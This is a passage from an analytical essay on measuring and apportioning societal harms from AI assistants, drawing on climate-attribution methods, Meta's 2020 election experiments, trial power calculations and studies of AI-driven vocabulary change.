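The Hamm court divided responsibility in proportion to emissions. Callahan and Mankin calculated the effect of removing one company's emissions at a time, and Quilcaille and colleagues averaged the effects of removing and adding each company's emissions. The three methods give broadly similar answers for climate damage because the companies' separate effects nearly add up to their combined effect. Two invented cases show what happens when separate effects don't add up in this way.

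In the first, two AI assistants give voters the same wrong registration deadline. Either assistant alone would mislead 8 per cent of voters. Many people consult both, so together they mislead 10 per cent: 6 per cent hear the error from both, 2 per cent only from provider A, and 2 per cent only from provider B.

In the second case, residents use the assistants to write to a public consultation. The council can read 10,000 submissions and will abandon the consultation if it gets more. Each assistant's users send 6,000. Either assistant alone would do no harm, but together they end the consultation, a loss scored as 10 in the table.

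| | Overlap: wrong deadline | Threshold: consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with A alone | 8 | 0 |
| Harm with B alone | 8 | 0 |
| Harm with both | 10 | 10 |
| Each provider's share, by removing it | 2 | 10 |
| Each provider's share, by adding it to a world with neither | 8 | 0 |
| Each provider's Shapley value | 5 | 5 |

Removal badly understates the harm in the first case, since the two providers' shares add up to only 4 out of 10. Each provider can truthfully say it contributed little, because the other would have misled most of the same people. In the second case, removal counts the harm twice, because stopping either provider would save the whole consultation.

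A provider's Shapley value is the harm it adds when providers are introduced one at a time, averaged over every possible order. These values always add up to the total harm. In the deadline case, A adds 8 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, which averages 5. This equals the number of voters only A misled, plus half of those who heard the error from both providers.

In the town with the empty site, three assistants that favoured the same five ideas together raised uniformity by 17.5 points. The removal method attributes 9.7 points to each assistant and the addition method 1.9, and neither set of shares adds up to the total. The Shapley value divides the total equally, at 5.8 points each. Each share stays at 5.8 if a missing assistant's users switch to a rival, even though removing one provider would then change nothing.

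With two providers, Quilcaille and colleagues' average equals the Shapley value. With more, it can fail to attribute a harm to anyone. Suppose a third assistant also sends the council 6,000 submissions. Removing any one provider still leaves 12,000, so the consultation fails anyway, and one provider alone does no harm. Both effects are zero, so the average gives none of the three any responsibility for the harm they caused together. The Shapley value gives each a third, but to calculate it an analyst needs the harm for every combination of providers, and ten providers have 1,024 combinations.

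Proportional sharing, the Hamm court's method, needs only a count of something that each party contributes. If A's users send the council 9,000 submissions and B's send 3,000, A would bear three-quarters of the blame. The Shapley value would still split the blame evenly, because neither provider's submissions alone would have exceeded the council's limit. Proportional sharing seems fairer here, since each submission takes up the same amount of the council's time. It is harder to apply to the wrong deadline, because a provider with three times as many users might have given the wrong date to far fewer people.

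Each of these rules also depends on what counts as one provider. If A offers the same assistant under two brand names and an analyst treats them as separate companies, B's Shapley value in the deadline case falls from 5 to 4 and A's rises to 6, although nothing has changed for voters. RWE raised a similar problem when it argued that its subsidiaries, not the parent company, ran the power stations. The Hamm court attributed the emissions to the parent because it controlled the subsidiaries. An AI regulator would need a similar rule for brands and for companies that build applications on another company's model.

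A fair share of the blame is a poor guide to what a regulator should do. Each provider has a Shapley value of 5 in both cases. But the regulator could save the consultation by restraining one provider, and would have to correct both assistants to inform most of the voters.

### Marginal risk and available rivals

Developers use the removal method when they report "marginal risk" relative to models that are already available. Suppose a regulator accepts any assistant that misleads no more than 3 per cent of voters. Provider A's assistant comes first and misleads 8 per cent, so it would fail. If A launches it anyway, provider B can report that its own assistant misleads only a further 2 per cent of voters, and pass. When A next updates its assistant, it can compare a world with both assistants to one with only B's, report 2 points, and pass as well. Both reports are accurate, but the two assistants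 together leave 10 per cent of voters with the wrong date.

Developers can defend the practice, because the marginal figure is the right one for a company deciding alone whether to withhold a model. If B stayed off the market, only 2 per cent of voters would be spared, or fewer if B's users went to A instead, so it would be wrong to tell B that withdrawing would spare 8 per cent.

The figure is misleading when a company uses it to argue that its contribution is acceptable. B's 2 points depend on A continuing to make the same mistake, and A's depend on B doing the same. Correcting both assistants would help 10 per cent of voters, more than the two marginal figures combined. The Essen court's reasoning about RWE had the same flaw. Every emitter could say that the flood risk would remain without its emissions, so nobody would be responsible for it.

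The choice of counterfactual affects a company's share of the harm even more than the arithmetic does. Callahan and Mankin remove Chevron's emissions, leave every other company's unchanged, and explicitly ignore how the oil market would have responded. If they had assumed that rivals would pump the missing oil, Chevron's share of the damage would have shrunk, perhaps close to nothing. A marginal-risk claim does assume that rivals fill the gap. That assumption suits a forecast of what one company's withdrawal would achieve, but a court or regulator dividing responsibility should hold the rivals' behavior fixed.

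Marginal risk can also err in the opposite direction, by understating harm. In the consultation case, if two providers launched in the same week and each compared itself with the assistants already available, both would report no added harm.

A provider that makes a contribution-bounding claim should therefore say which calculation it used. With a limit of 3 per cent of voters, both providers pass by removal but fail by addition and by Shapley value. The most useful report would give the harm with the provider alone, with its rivals alone, and with all of them. A reader could then work out the rest, but a provider can't produce the last two figures from its own records.

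### Where the analogy fails

Mixing in the atmosphere makes it easier for scientists to trace the effect of a company's emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a German power station warms a Peruvian glacier about as much as a tonne from Texas, so they don't need to follow individual molecules. RWE argued that mixing made its emissions untraceable. Klein (2025) quotes the Hamm court, which described the causal chain alleged by Lliuya as almost linear and physically calculable.

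The addition is imperfect even for the climate. Quilcaille and colleagues note that oceans and land absorb part of what a company emits, so two companies with equal total emissions can have contributed differently if one emitted earlier. They warn that the effects on other extremes, such as heavy rain, may not change linearly with warming.

AI influence has no common unit like the tonne of emissions. The same number of conversations may narrow the range of a town's proposals if the assistant offers everyone the same five ideas, or widen it if the assistant offers unusual ones. A provider's contribution to the harm also depends on how similar the rival models are, and can be negative if its assistant favours different ideas from its rivals'.

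The closest climate equivalent to most of an assistant's effects on opinion is probably aerosols, the fine particles that also come from burning fuel. They cool the climate, act regionally, and depend on the filters that a company's customers use. They reduce the fossil-fuel sector's overall contribution by about 10 per cent. Quilcaille and colleagues left them out because dividing their effects among individual companies would be very difficult.

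The other difference is that climate scientists can model the counterfactual, a planet without human emissions, because they know the physics, and they can check the model against temperature records. Callahan and Mankin's model produced 1.05 °C of warming for the 2010s, compared with a best estimate of 1.07 °C from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on climate. Nobody has a comparable model of public opinion or a good record of what people thought before AI assistants.

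But the last step of Callahan and Mankin's estimate, from heat to lost income, comes from statistics on how regional economies fared in hotter and cooler years, not from physics. An economist could try the same for AI by comparing places or periods with more and less use of assistants. Hot years arrive whatever a region's economy is doing, but people choose whether to use an assistant. Differences in use caused by an outage, or by a launch that reached some regions before others, would therefore make a better comparison.

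### What would replace tonnes and physics

To apportion a harm among AI providers, researchers would need substitutes for each link in the climate chain:

- **Exposure.** They would need to know how many people use each assistant, how much, and for which subjects, including applications that other companies build on a provider's model. The database behind both *Nature* studies estimates emissions from companies' production records and standard factors for each fuel, and covers about 75 per cent of fossil-fuel and cement emissions since 1850. AI has no such database.
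- **Strength.** For each assistant and subject, they would need to measure how far a given amount of use shifts or narrows what people think. This would replace the warming per tonne.
- **Combined effects.** In the deadline case an analyst needs four numbers: the harm with neither provider, with each alone, and with both. Without these, nobody can tell an overlap from a threshold.
- **Switching.** Researchers would have to find out where a provider's users go when it disappears, since that determines what its withdrawal would achieve.
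- **An unaided baseline.** Somebody has to keep measuring what people think or write without AI, and account for spillovers.

The wrong deadline is the easiest harm to measure this way, while a loss of variety in opinion is harder to measure at every step. For a consultation, the council could do much of the attribution itself by asking people which assistant they had used, if they answered honestly.

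Some choices would remain even with perfect data. Callahan and Mankin found that an emitter responsible for 5 per cent of global emissions caused $4.2 trillion in losses counting from 1850, but $2.5 trillion counting from 1990. They say courts and lawyers have to choose the date. The Hamm court started from the mid-1960s, when it thought a well-informed energy company could have foreseen the damage. If a court applied that test to AI, it would have to decide when a well-informed provider could have foreseen homogenization. Doshi and Hauser warned about lost diversity in 2024, so it would be hard to argue for a much later date.

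## What can large experiments run with technology companies show?

Nobody has a model of public opinion comparable to a climate model, but a company with millions of users can create a counterfactual by changing its product for a random subset of them and comparing that group with the rest. The two groups differ only by chance and by the change, so researchers don't have to separate its effect from everything else that shapes what people think. The best-documented attempt to study political opinion this way is the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both platforms.

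### How Meta and the academics divided the work

Meta paid for the project, and the academics took no money from the company. Meta's researchers and the academics planned the studies together, but the lead academics had the final say on the analysis and the text, and they registered their plans before they had any data. Meta could not block a result, but it could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it kept the individual-level data. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Michael Wagner, the project's official observer, explained that the academics checked code and watched Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen.

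Each experiment randomly gave some consenting American adults a changed version of a platform around the November 2020 election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues showed people the newest posts first instead of letting Meta's algorithm rank them. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes an experiment in which another team hid reshares, the posts that people pass on from others. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics, as far as they could without leaving some feeds nearly empty.

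In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) offered a random 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. The rest got $25 to stay off for one week, so the comparison covers five weeks.

Two more experiments appeared in 2026. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes an experiment that removed political ads. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues removed posts from sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught publishing falsehoods.

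| Change | Participants | Length | Immediate effect | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Three months | 21 per cent less time on Facebook | No significant change |
| No reshares | From a pool of 193,880 who consented | Three months | Less political news | No significant change |
| Fewer like-minded posts | 23,377 on Facebook | Three months | Like-minded share of the feed fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent | No measurable change |
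| Account switched off | 19,857 on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram | Five weeks more than the control group | Daily use fell by about 83 per cent | Down 0.03 standard deviations, not significant |
| No political ads | 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram | Six weeks | Political ads removed | No detectable change |
| No untrustworthy sources | Nearly 16,000 | Three months | Exposure in the targeted feeds fell by about 70 per cent | No detectable change |

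The experiments also found effects on other outcomes. People who left Facebook took part in politics less, mainly because they posted and signed petitions less online. They were worse at telling recent news events from invented ones, by 0.098 standard deviations, which is a little under a fifth of the gap between college graduates and everyone else. But they may have become slightly better at recognising false stories. Removing reshares also reduced knowledge of the news. The same product can therefore both inform and misinform its users, and a provider that reported only one of these effects would mislead its readers.

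### Was the control group using ordinary Facebook?

During the experiments, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes may have made the algorithm look more protective than it usually is. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithm's feed than in the chronological one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate set of Meta's data and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after the election, probably because of the emergency changes.

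For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the algorithm's feed contained about 59. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithm's figure by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, a rough calculation suggests that the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, which is 22 per cent fewer than the chronological feed instead of 41 per cent fewer. The true correction is probably smaller, because the drop began on 3 November, almost halfway through the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues add that the two teams measured untrustworthiness differently, and that a post-election surge in misinformation might have hidden an even larger effect of the emergency changes.

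Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but they didn't report the emergency changes. Their comparison is still a fair test of the two feeds that people saw. According to Courthouse News, Wagner said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers didn't discuss them widely.

The criticism weakens the finding about attitudes less. The emergency changes made the two feeds differ more than usual, which should have made any effect on beliefs easier to detect. But they made effects harder to detect in the 2026 experiment with untrustworthy sources, because Meta had already removed some of the content that the researchers wanted to remove. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu estimates that the experiment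 removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day.

An AI provider would face the same problem more often. It might update its assistant several times during a three-month trial, or change the assistant's hidden instructions, and each change would alter what the control group was using. The provider would have to freeze the control version or publish a dated log of every change.

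### Who chose the questions?

Wagner observed the project for more than 500 hours and called the research rigorous and trustworthy. He nevertheless argued in his *Science* assessment, "Independence by Permission", that future collaborations should not copy the arrangement.

Meta let the academics choose among experiments with existing features but not design new ones, though some had wanted to invent features that might reduce polarization. Meta also declined to give one team data on who follows whom. After a journal accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was already using some network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer information nobody had asked for.

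Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. Experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish, which is an innocent reason for this order. But the first papers attracted headlines suggesting that Facebook hadn't ruined politics, while the broader study of what people saw on the platform had to wait.

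Meta then claimed more than the evidence supported. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, said there was little evidence that the main features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization or have "meaningful effects" on it. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed that the claim went beyond the papers and the wider research. The academics had persuaded Meta not to publish the statement before the papers came out.

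Guess defended the project as "a successful model for collaboration" in an announcement by Princeton SPIA (2023), his university's school of public affairs. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claims that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Guess can reasonably argue that the individual results are credible, because Meta could not have suppressed an embarrassing one. But a safety case also needs a complete list of hazards, and when a company decides which experiments are possible, we cannot assume that it has tested the most worrying ones.

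### What individual trials miss

Most of these experiments compared individuals, but people influence one another. In 2010, researchers randomized which of 61 million Facebook users saw messages encouraging them to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that the messages led about 60,000 more people to vote directly and another 280,000 through their friends. Comparing people who saw the messages with people who didn't would therefore have found less than a fifth of the effect. The researchers found the rest by also comparing the two groups' friends.

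An individual trial of an AI assistant could miss just as much. In the simplified model of opinion described earlier, an assistant that shifted every message by one point eventually moved the average opinion by four. Suppose a provider tests that assistant on a few hundred people in a city of millions. The messages they read shift by one point, and the model gives those messages 80 per cent of the weight, so their opinions shift by 0.8 points. Nobody else has the assistant, so their friends' opinions don't change and the shift doesn't build on itself. The trial would correctly measure a shift of 0.8 points, but giving the assistant to everyone would eventually shift the average opinion by four points, five times as much.

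The local newspaper is a worse case. If a trial gave an assistant to a random half of the town's residents and the paper lost enough subscribers to close, the other half would lose their council news too. A survey would find both groups equally badly informed, and the trial would show no effect. Allcott and colleagues warn about changes of this kind, which economists call "general equilibrium" effects. If many people left Facebook at once, that could affect how everyone gets information and what news organisations cover, which a study that switches off a few thousand accounts can't detect.

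According to Iyer, Guess and colleagues noted that people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds the algorithm had ranked, so it may have kept influencing them indirectly. Participants who left Facebook also spent about 11 more minutes a day on Instagram, other social media and news apps, which was roughly a quarter of the time the control group spent on Facebook's mobile app. If a provider paid people to give up its assistant, many might switch to a rival that gave the same answers. The trial would then understate the harm, as the removal method does when rivals overlap.

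Comparing the friends of treated and untreated users, as in the 2010 Facebook experiment, would help to measure spillovers. Facebook knows who a user's friends are, but an AI provider usually doesn't know whom its users talk to, so it would have to ask them.

### What randomizing communities costs

The alternative is to randomize whole communities. A provider could give every resident of some towns a new version of its assistant and every resident of others the old one, then survey both groups. Spillovers would stay within each town to the extent that people mostly influence their neighbours.

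Detecting small effects requires large trials. A trial with two equal groups needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² people in each, where δ is the effect to be detected, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size δ. Detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations therefore requires about 39,000 people per group.

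Dean Eckles, a former Facebook employee, predicted that the 2020 experiments would have effects about that small. He wrote down his predictions before he saw the papers, as he explains in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*. None of his predicted effects on survey answers exceeded 0.02 standard deviations. He judged that the experiments would have "severe power problems", and the reported standard errors, mostly 0.01 or more, were consistent with this. An experiment with a standard error of 0.01 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.028 or larger.

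Researchers can run a trial with fewer participants if they ask people the same questions beforehand, because earlier answers predict later ones. With about 11,700 people per group, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.037 for the trial by Nyhan and colleagues. They report 0.019 for affective polarization, which measures how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Without the extra information, the trial would have needed nearly four times as many people to detect an effect that small.

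Residents of the same town tend to have similar opinions, so each additional person surveyed there adds less information. The sample must therefore be larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people surveyed in each town and ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between towns. If m is 1,000 and ρ is only 0.01, the factor is about 11, and the trial needs about 430,000 people in 430 towns per group. At the $45 that Allcott and colleagues offered for three surveys, surveying both groups would cost about $39 million.

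Surveying fewer people in more towns is cheaper. With 100 people from each town, the factor falls to about two, so the trial needs 78,000 people in 780 towns per group, and the surveys cost about $7 million. But the provider would have to control which assistant people used in 1,560 towns. With the same correlation, the trial would need at least about 390 towns per group, however many people it surveyed in each.

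However, these figures assume that the effect on a whole town is as small as the effect on an individual. If spillovers multiplied an effect of 0.02 by five, as in the model of opinion, the trial would have to detect an effect of 0.1. That would take about 17,000 people per group in only 17 towns, or a few more to allow for the small number of towns. Large spillovers are easier to detect, so trials that randomize communities can be smaller in the cases where they matter most.

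Some harms are too widespread to study by randomizing towns. The closure of a national newspaper, for example, affects every town, and there are too few countries to randomize instead. A provider could still learn something by launching a feature region by region in random order.

### Experiments without the company

Researchers don't always need a platform's cooperation. In earlier trials, they used adverts to recruit people who would deactivate Facebook. Allcott and colleagues cite one from before the 2018 US midterm elections, in which adverts reached 1.9 million users and 2,897 completed the first survey and entered the trial. Leaving Facebook reduced their polarization on political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. The 2020 trial, with a much larger sample, ruled out effects beyond 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results may differ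 because a presidential campaign exposed people to politics whether or not they used Facebook, or because the two surveys asked about different issues.

*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar trial during the 2022 French presidential election. As in earlier trials, people who left Facebook knew less about the news and felt slightly better. Across all the trials combined, the improvement in well-being was 0.05 standard deviations. The independent trials and the one run with Meta had similar results, which is a good reason to trust the finding about knowledge.

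Outside researchers can ask people to stop using a product more easily than they can change the product. A researcher could write a browser extension that reorders a feed after the platform delivers it. But the extension would only rearrange posts that the platform had already chosen, and it would miss people who use the mobile app.

AI assistants are easier for outsiders to study in this respect, because many providers sell access to their models. A research team can build its own assistant, give it different instructions for different groups and record every answer. Agarwal and colleagues did something similar with GPT-4o. But such a team cannot easily see how people use the commercial product over months, or how the product's memory of them changes its answers. The provider has those records, although users' privacy limits how much it can share.

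The four-week chatbot trial that Li and colleagues describe randomized the type of use but not the amount, so it could not show whether heavy use caused harm. A trial that randomized the amount could, much as the deactivation studies do for Facebook. But it would still compare individuals, so it could provide little evidence about whether the range of ideas in a town was narrowing.

Researchers can measure part of that harm in individual trials if they compare the spread of answers as well as the average. If opinions roughly follow a bell curve, a trial as large as the one on like-minded sources could reliably detect a 5 per cent difference in variance between the groups. But it would miss any narrowing of opinion that users passed on to other people.

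### What a null result supports in a safety case

Experimenters usually assume there is no effect until the data show one, whereas a safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. A finding of no significant effect therefore doesn't meet the burden of proof, because even a trial with ten participants would probably produce the same result. The useful evidence is the range of effects that the trial can rule out.

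Suppose a regulator decides that a product must not change political polarization by more than 0.05 standard deviations. The deactivation trial ruled out effects on issue polarization beyond 0.04, so it supports the claim that the product stayed within this limit for those five weeks. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 or more across their eight outcomes, which is too imprecise to support the claim, although a headline could make it sound just as reassuring. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. At that rate, 0.12 is almost six years of growth.

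Statistical corrections can also work against safety. People who left Facebook reported slightly fewer net votes for Donald Trump, a difference equivalent to 1.3 per cent of his voters switching to Joe Biden. The 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero. However, Allcott and colleagues tested many outcomes, and the result narrowly missed their threshold for significance after they corrected for the number of tests. The correction is good practice because it guards against false discoveries. But in a safety case, missing a real effect is the worse mistake, so a provider shouldn't describe such a result as evidence of no effect on an election.

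A short trial can't rule out a harm that builds up slowly. If a product added 0.002 standard deviations to polarization every five weeks, and none of it wore off, it would add about 0.021 a year, as much as the whole national trend. Detecting a five-week effect that small would take about 3.9 million people per group. The effect might well wear off, since persuasion is often small and temporary, as Nyhan and colleagues point out. They also found no sign that the results differed between longstanding and newer users, but they say their design can't capture the effects of years of use.

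Reducing exposure may not reveal what the original exposure did. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues cut the number of like-minded posts people saw instead of increasing it, and they warn that an increase might polarize people more than a decrease depolarizes them. Views that hardened over ten years on Facebook may not soften in three months. Similarly, taking an AI assistant away from people who have relied on it for years might not show how it had changed them.

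The experiments are better evidence about remedies. They suggest that chronological feeds, fewer like-minded posts or a ban on political ads would not have reduced polarization much during that election. A provider could cite them against a critic who claimed that one of these changes would quickly fix the problem. But they don't show that the platform played no part in causing polarization, which is roughly what Clegg concluded.

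Average results also provide little evidence about unusual users. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found that exposure to untrustworthy sources was low on average but highly concentrated. According to Rizoiu, such sources supplied about 60 per cent of the political and social content that the most exposed 2.5 per cent of Facebook users (nearly six million accounts) saw from pages and groups. Bergeron-Boutin's team found no effect on heavy consumers either, but their estimates for this group were less precise. The experiment also counted sources as untrustworthy only if fact-checkers had caught them at least twice, so it provides little evidence about misleading posts that fact-checkers had missed.

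The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the deactivation study, and 52,821 of them, about one in 200, agreed to take part and were willing to leave. Allcott and colleagues weighted the results to match the platform's users on characteristics such as race, education and party, but this can't correct for other differences between people who would give up Facebook for $150 and people who wouldn't.

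Finally, a safety case holds only for a given environment, and Facebook's has changed. Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States in April 2025. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' intervention relied on that programme to identify untrustworthy sources, and they acknowledge that it "is no longer possible" there and that exposure to falsehoods could increase considerably. To cite their result for today's Facebook, a provider would first have to show that people still see as little of this material as they did in 2020.

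## How can harmful drift be told from harmless change?

Trials like Meta's need a comparison group that doesn't have the product or has a different version of it. Once AI assistants have spread through a whole country and affect even people who never use them, researchers can only compare the population with its own past. This can show that people have changed, and sometimes that AI is the reason, but statistics can't settle whether the change is bad.

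### Finding a break in a trend

The usual method is an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an event and measures how far later data depart from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain it with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on 10 January 2005. Their data are monthly hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, over 59 months. The model, as Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected it in 2020, is

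Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

where Y is the outcome, T is time, T₀ is the date of the ban, and X is 0 before the ban and 1 after it. β₁ is the trend that already existed, β₂ is a sudden jump, and β₃ is a change in slope. Earlier evidence suggested that the acute heart risks of passive smoking disappear quickly, so the analysts expected a jump and left out β₃. Admissions fell by 11 per cent. Analysts should decide what kind of change to expect before they look at the results, because choosing whichever version fits best can make a chance fluctuation look like an effect.

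The method works best when the event has a clear date and the outcome responds quickly. Lung cancer would have been a poor choice for the Italian study because it appears after long and variable delays. Other changes at about the same time can also mislead. Italian hospitals, for example, had been introducing a new test for heart damage since 2000, which could have altered how many cases they found.

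### What the "delve" studies can and can't establish

AI's effect on vocabulary suits the method well. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its early models strongly favoured certain words, such as "delve".

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, drew a straight line through each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it. On that trend, 33 per cent of abstracts in December 2025 would have contained "these", but 50 per cent did. Even if AI put "these" into every abstract it was used on, it could have added the word only to the 67 per cent of those that would otherwise have lacked it. So AI must have been used on at least 17/67, or about a quarter, of all abstracts. Repeating the calculation with large sets of words that AI uses unusually often, they found signs of AI in 68 per cent of abstracts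 and 89 per cent of full papers.

All of this assumes that the line still describes how people would write without AI. Holzwarth and colleagues admit that this assumption becomes "more tenuous" each year, because people may start to copy AI's style or deliberately avoid it.

The method can also find effects that don't exist. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) ran a similar analysis on years before ChatGPT, when the true effect was zero. Changes in the mix of journals and in abstract layout made some words look 30 times as common as the trend predicted. Even after corrections, single words could show a false excess of up to 2.2 percentage points, so Lee counts only what exceeds that level. By this standard, Korean abstracts showed no effect in 2023. The rise began in late 2024, and by 2026 a verb meaning "suggest" appeared in 21.4 per cent of abstracts,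 against a predicted 5.3 per cent.

When a change is measured therefore matters as much as its size. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news writing from 2020–2021 with that from 2023–2024 and found that AI-associated words had become more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. According to Lee, Korean was among the eight, so anyone relying only on data through 2024 would have concluded that AI had not affected it.

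Writers can paste in a word without adopting it, so speech is better evidence that people's own vocabulary has changed. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared unscripted podcasts from before and after 2022 and found a moderate rise in the use of 20 words that AI favours. "Delve" rose by 47 per cent, but only from about 32 uses to 47 in samples of about 11 million words each, too few to rule out chance. Anderson and colleagues also point out that many of the 20 words were already becoming more common, and that they can't show how usage would have changed without AI.

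In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, since updated with podcasts up to April 2026, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. They based the estimate on a combination of other words whose use had followed the same path as "delve" before ChatGPT, leaving out close synonyms and words that ChatGPT clearly favours or avoids. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. When they repeated the procedure on 100 of the comparison words, none departed as far from its own estimate.

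They also used a form of change-point detection, which estimates when a trend changed instead of assuming the date. For the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, they tested every month as a possible change point. The trend showed almost no change at the 28 dates whose follow-up periods ended before ChatGPT's release, and a clear change appeared only when the follow-up period reached the release.

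Use of "delve" in the same podcasts later fell to 15 per cent below its expected level, after the word became known as a sign of AI and OpenAI's newer models used it less. A provider measuring in early 2024 and another in 2026 would have reported opposite effects.

### Why opinion is harder to track

Opinions can take years to change, so they may behave more like lung cancer than like heart attacks. There is also no longer one dominant assistant whose release date could be used to compare opinions before and after.

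A slow change may also stay hidden however long researchers wait. Suppose surveys from before 2022 show that the town's effective number of ideas was steady at 40, but the estimate of the yearly trend has a margin of error of one idea per year. If assistants remove half an idea a year, the town loses five ideas in ten years, but the margin of error on the extended trend grows to ten. The loss and the margin grow at the same rate, and researchers can't narrow the margin by collecting more surveys from before ChatGPT.

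A comparison group would help, and analysts could build one as Yakura and colleagues did, using survey questions instead of words. They would match questions that all the assistants answer in much the same way with questions that the assistants answer differently but on which opinion had previously followed the same trend. This needs long series of surveys on many questions, and it fails if assistants also affect opinion on the comparison questions.

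Asking people whether opinion has narrowed is not a reliable test, because they may take an already narrowed range as normal. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of scientists took the fish stocks of its early years as normal, so nobody registered the whole decline. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive environmental change. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures they could classify. They warn that fisheries researchers who found no difference between generations may not have published their results.

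People who grow up with assistants might likewise think it normal to see only five ideas for an empty site. Researchers can guard against this by recording a baseline now and keeping the original answers for later generations to read. But an old baseline isn't necessarily a good one. Nearly everyone wants fish stocks to be larger, while a society can have excellent reasons for abandoning opinions it held in 1995.

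### Two shifts with the same numbers

Suppose 30 per cent of a country believes that NASA faked the Moon landings, and 30 per cent wants a higher top rate of income tax. Everyone starts using the same AI assistant, and two years later both figures are 10 per cent. On each question, the chance that two people picked at random agree has risen from 58 to 82 per cent. Any statistical test would find the same break in both series. Most people would welcome the change in belief about the Moon landings, but many would worry about the change in opinion on tax, including some who oppose the higher rate.

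Checking whether beliefs are true can identify some harmful drift, but not all of it. We can check that the Moon landings happened, and we can identify harmful convergence when two assistants give voters the same wrong registration deadline. But truth alone can't settle the right tax rate, which depends partly on values, or the choice of ideas for the empty site. Contested questions like these cause most of the worry about homogenized opinion. People can also reach a true belief in a bad way. Someone who stops believing the landings were faked only because an assistant told them to may accept its next claim just as easily.

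Another possible test is to ask people whether they endorse the change on reflection. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, stress that people have preferences about how their preferences change. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that if an AI system shapes what people want, their continued use of it no longer shows that it is good for them. The more influence the system has, the more important it is that people are told about the change, endorse it on reflection, and can contest or reverse it.

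A test based on endorsement must specify whether a person's judgment before or after the change counts. A voter who wanted a higher tax rate two years ago would have objected then to losing that view, but is now glad to have lost it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers having AI systems aim at what people would want if they were better informed or thought harder, but concludes that this leaves unsolved the deeper problem of what to do when even informed preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that philosophers still disagree about which changes of value are legitimate.

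Researchers could ask the voter before the change whether they accept being influenced in this way, then explain afterwards what happened and ask whether they still hold the new view. This would catch some manipulation, but it would miss the town's loss, because every resident would endorse their own proposal and the questions would not cover the 35 ideas that nobody put forward.

### Reasons, manipulation and what lies between

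Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and outright manipulation. On this view, whether a new consensus is legitimate depends on how the assistant changed people's minds. If it gave voters good arguments from several sides and they changed their views, the consensus is legitimate, even on tax. If it hid the arguments for a higher rate, the consensus is suspect, even if the lower rate is better.

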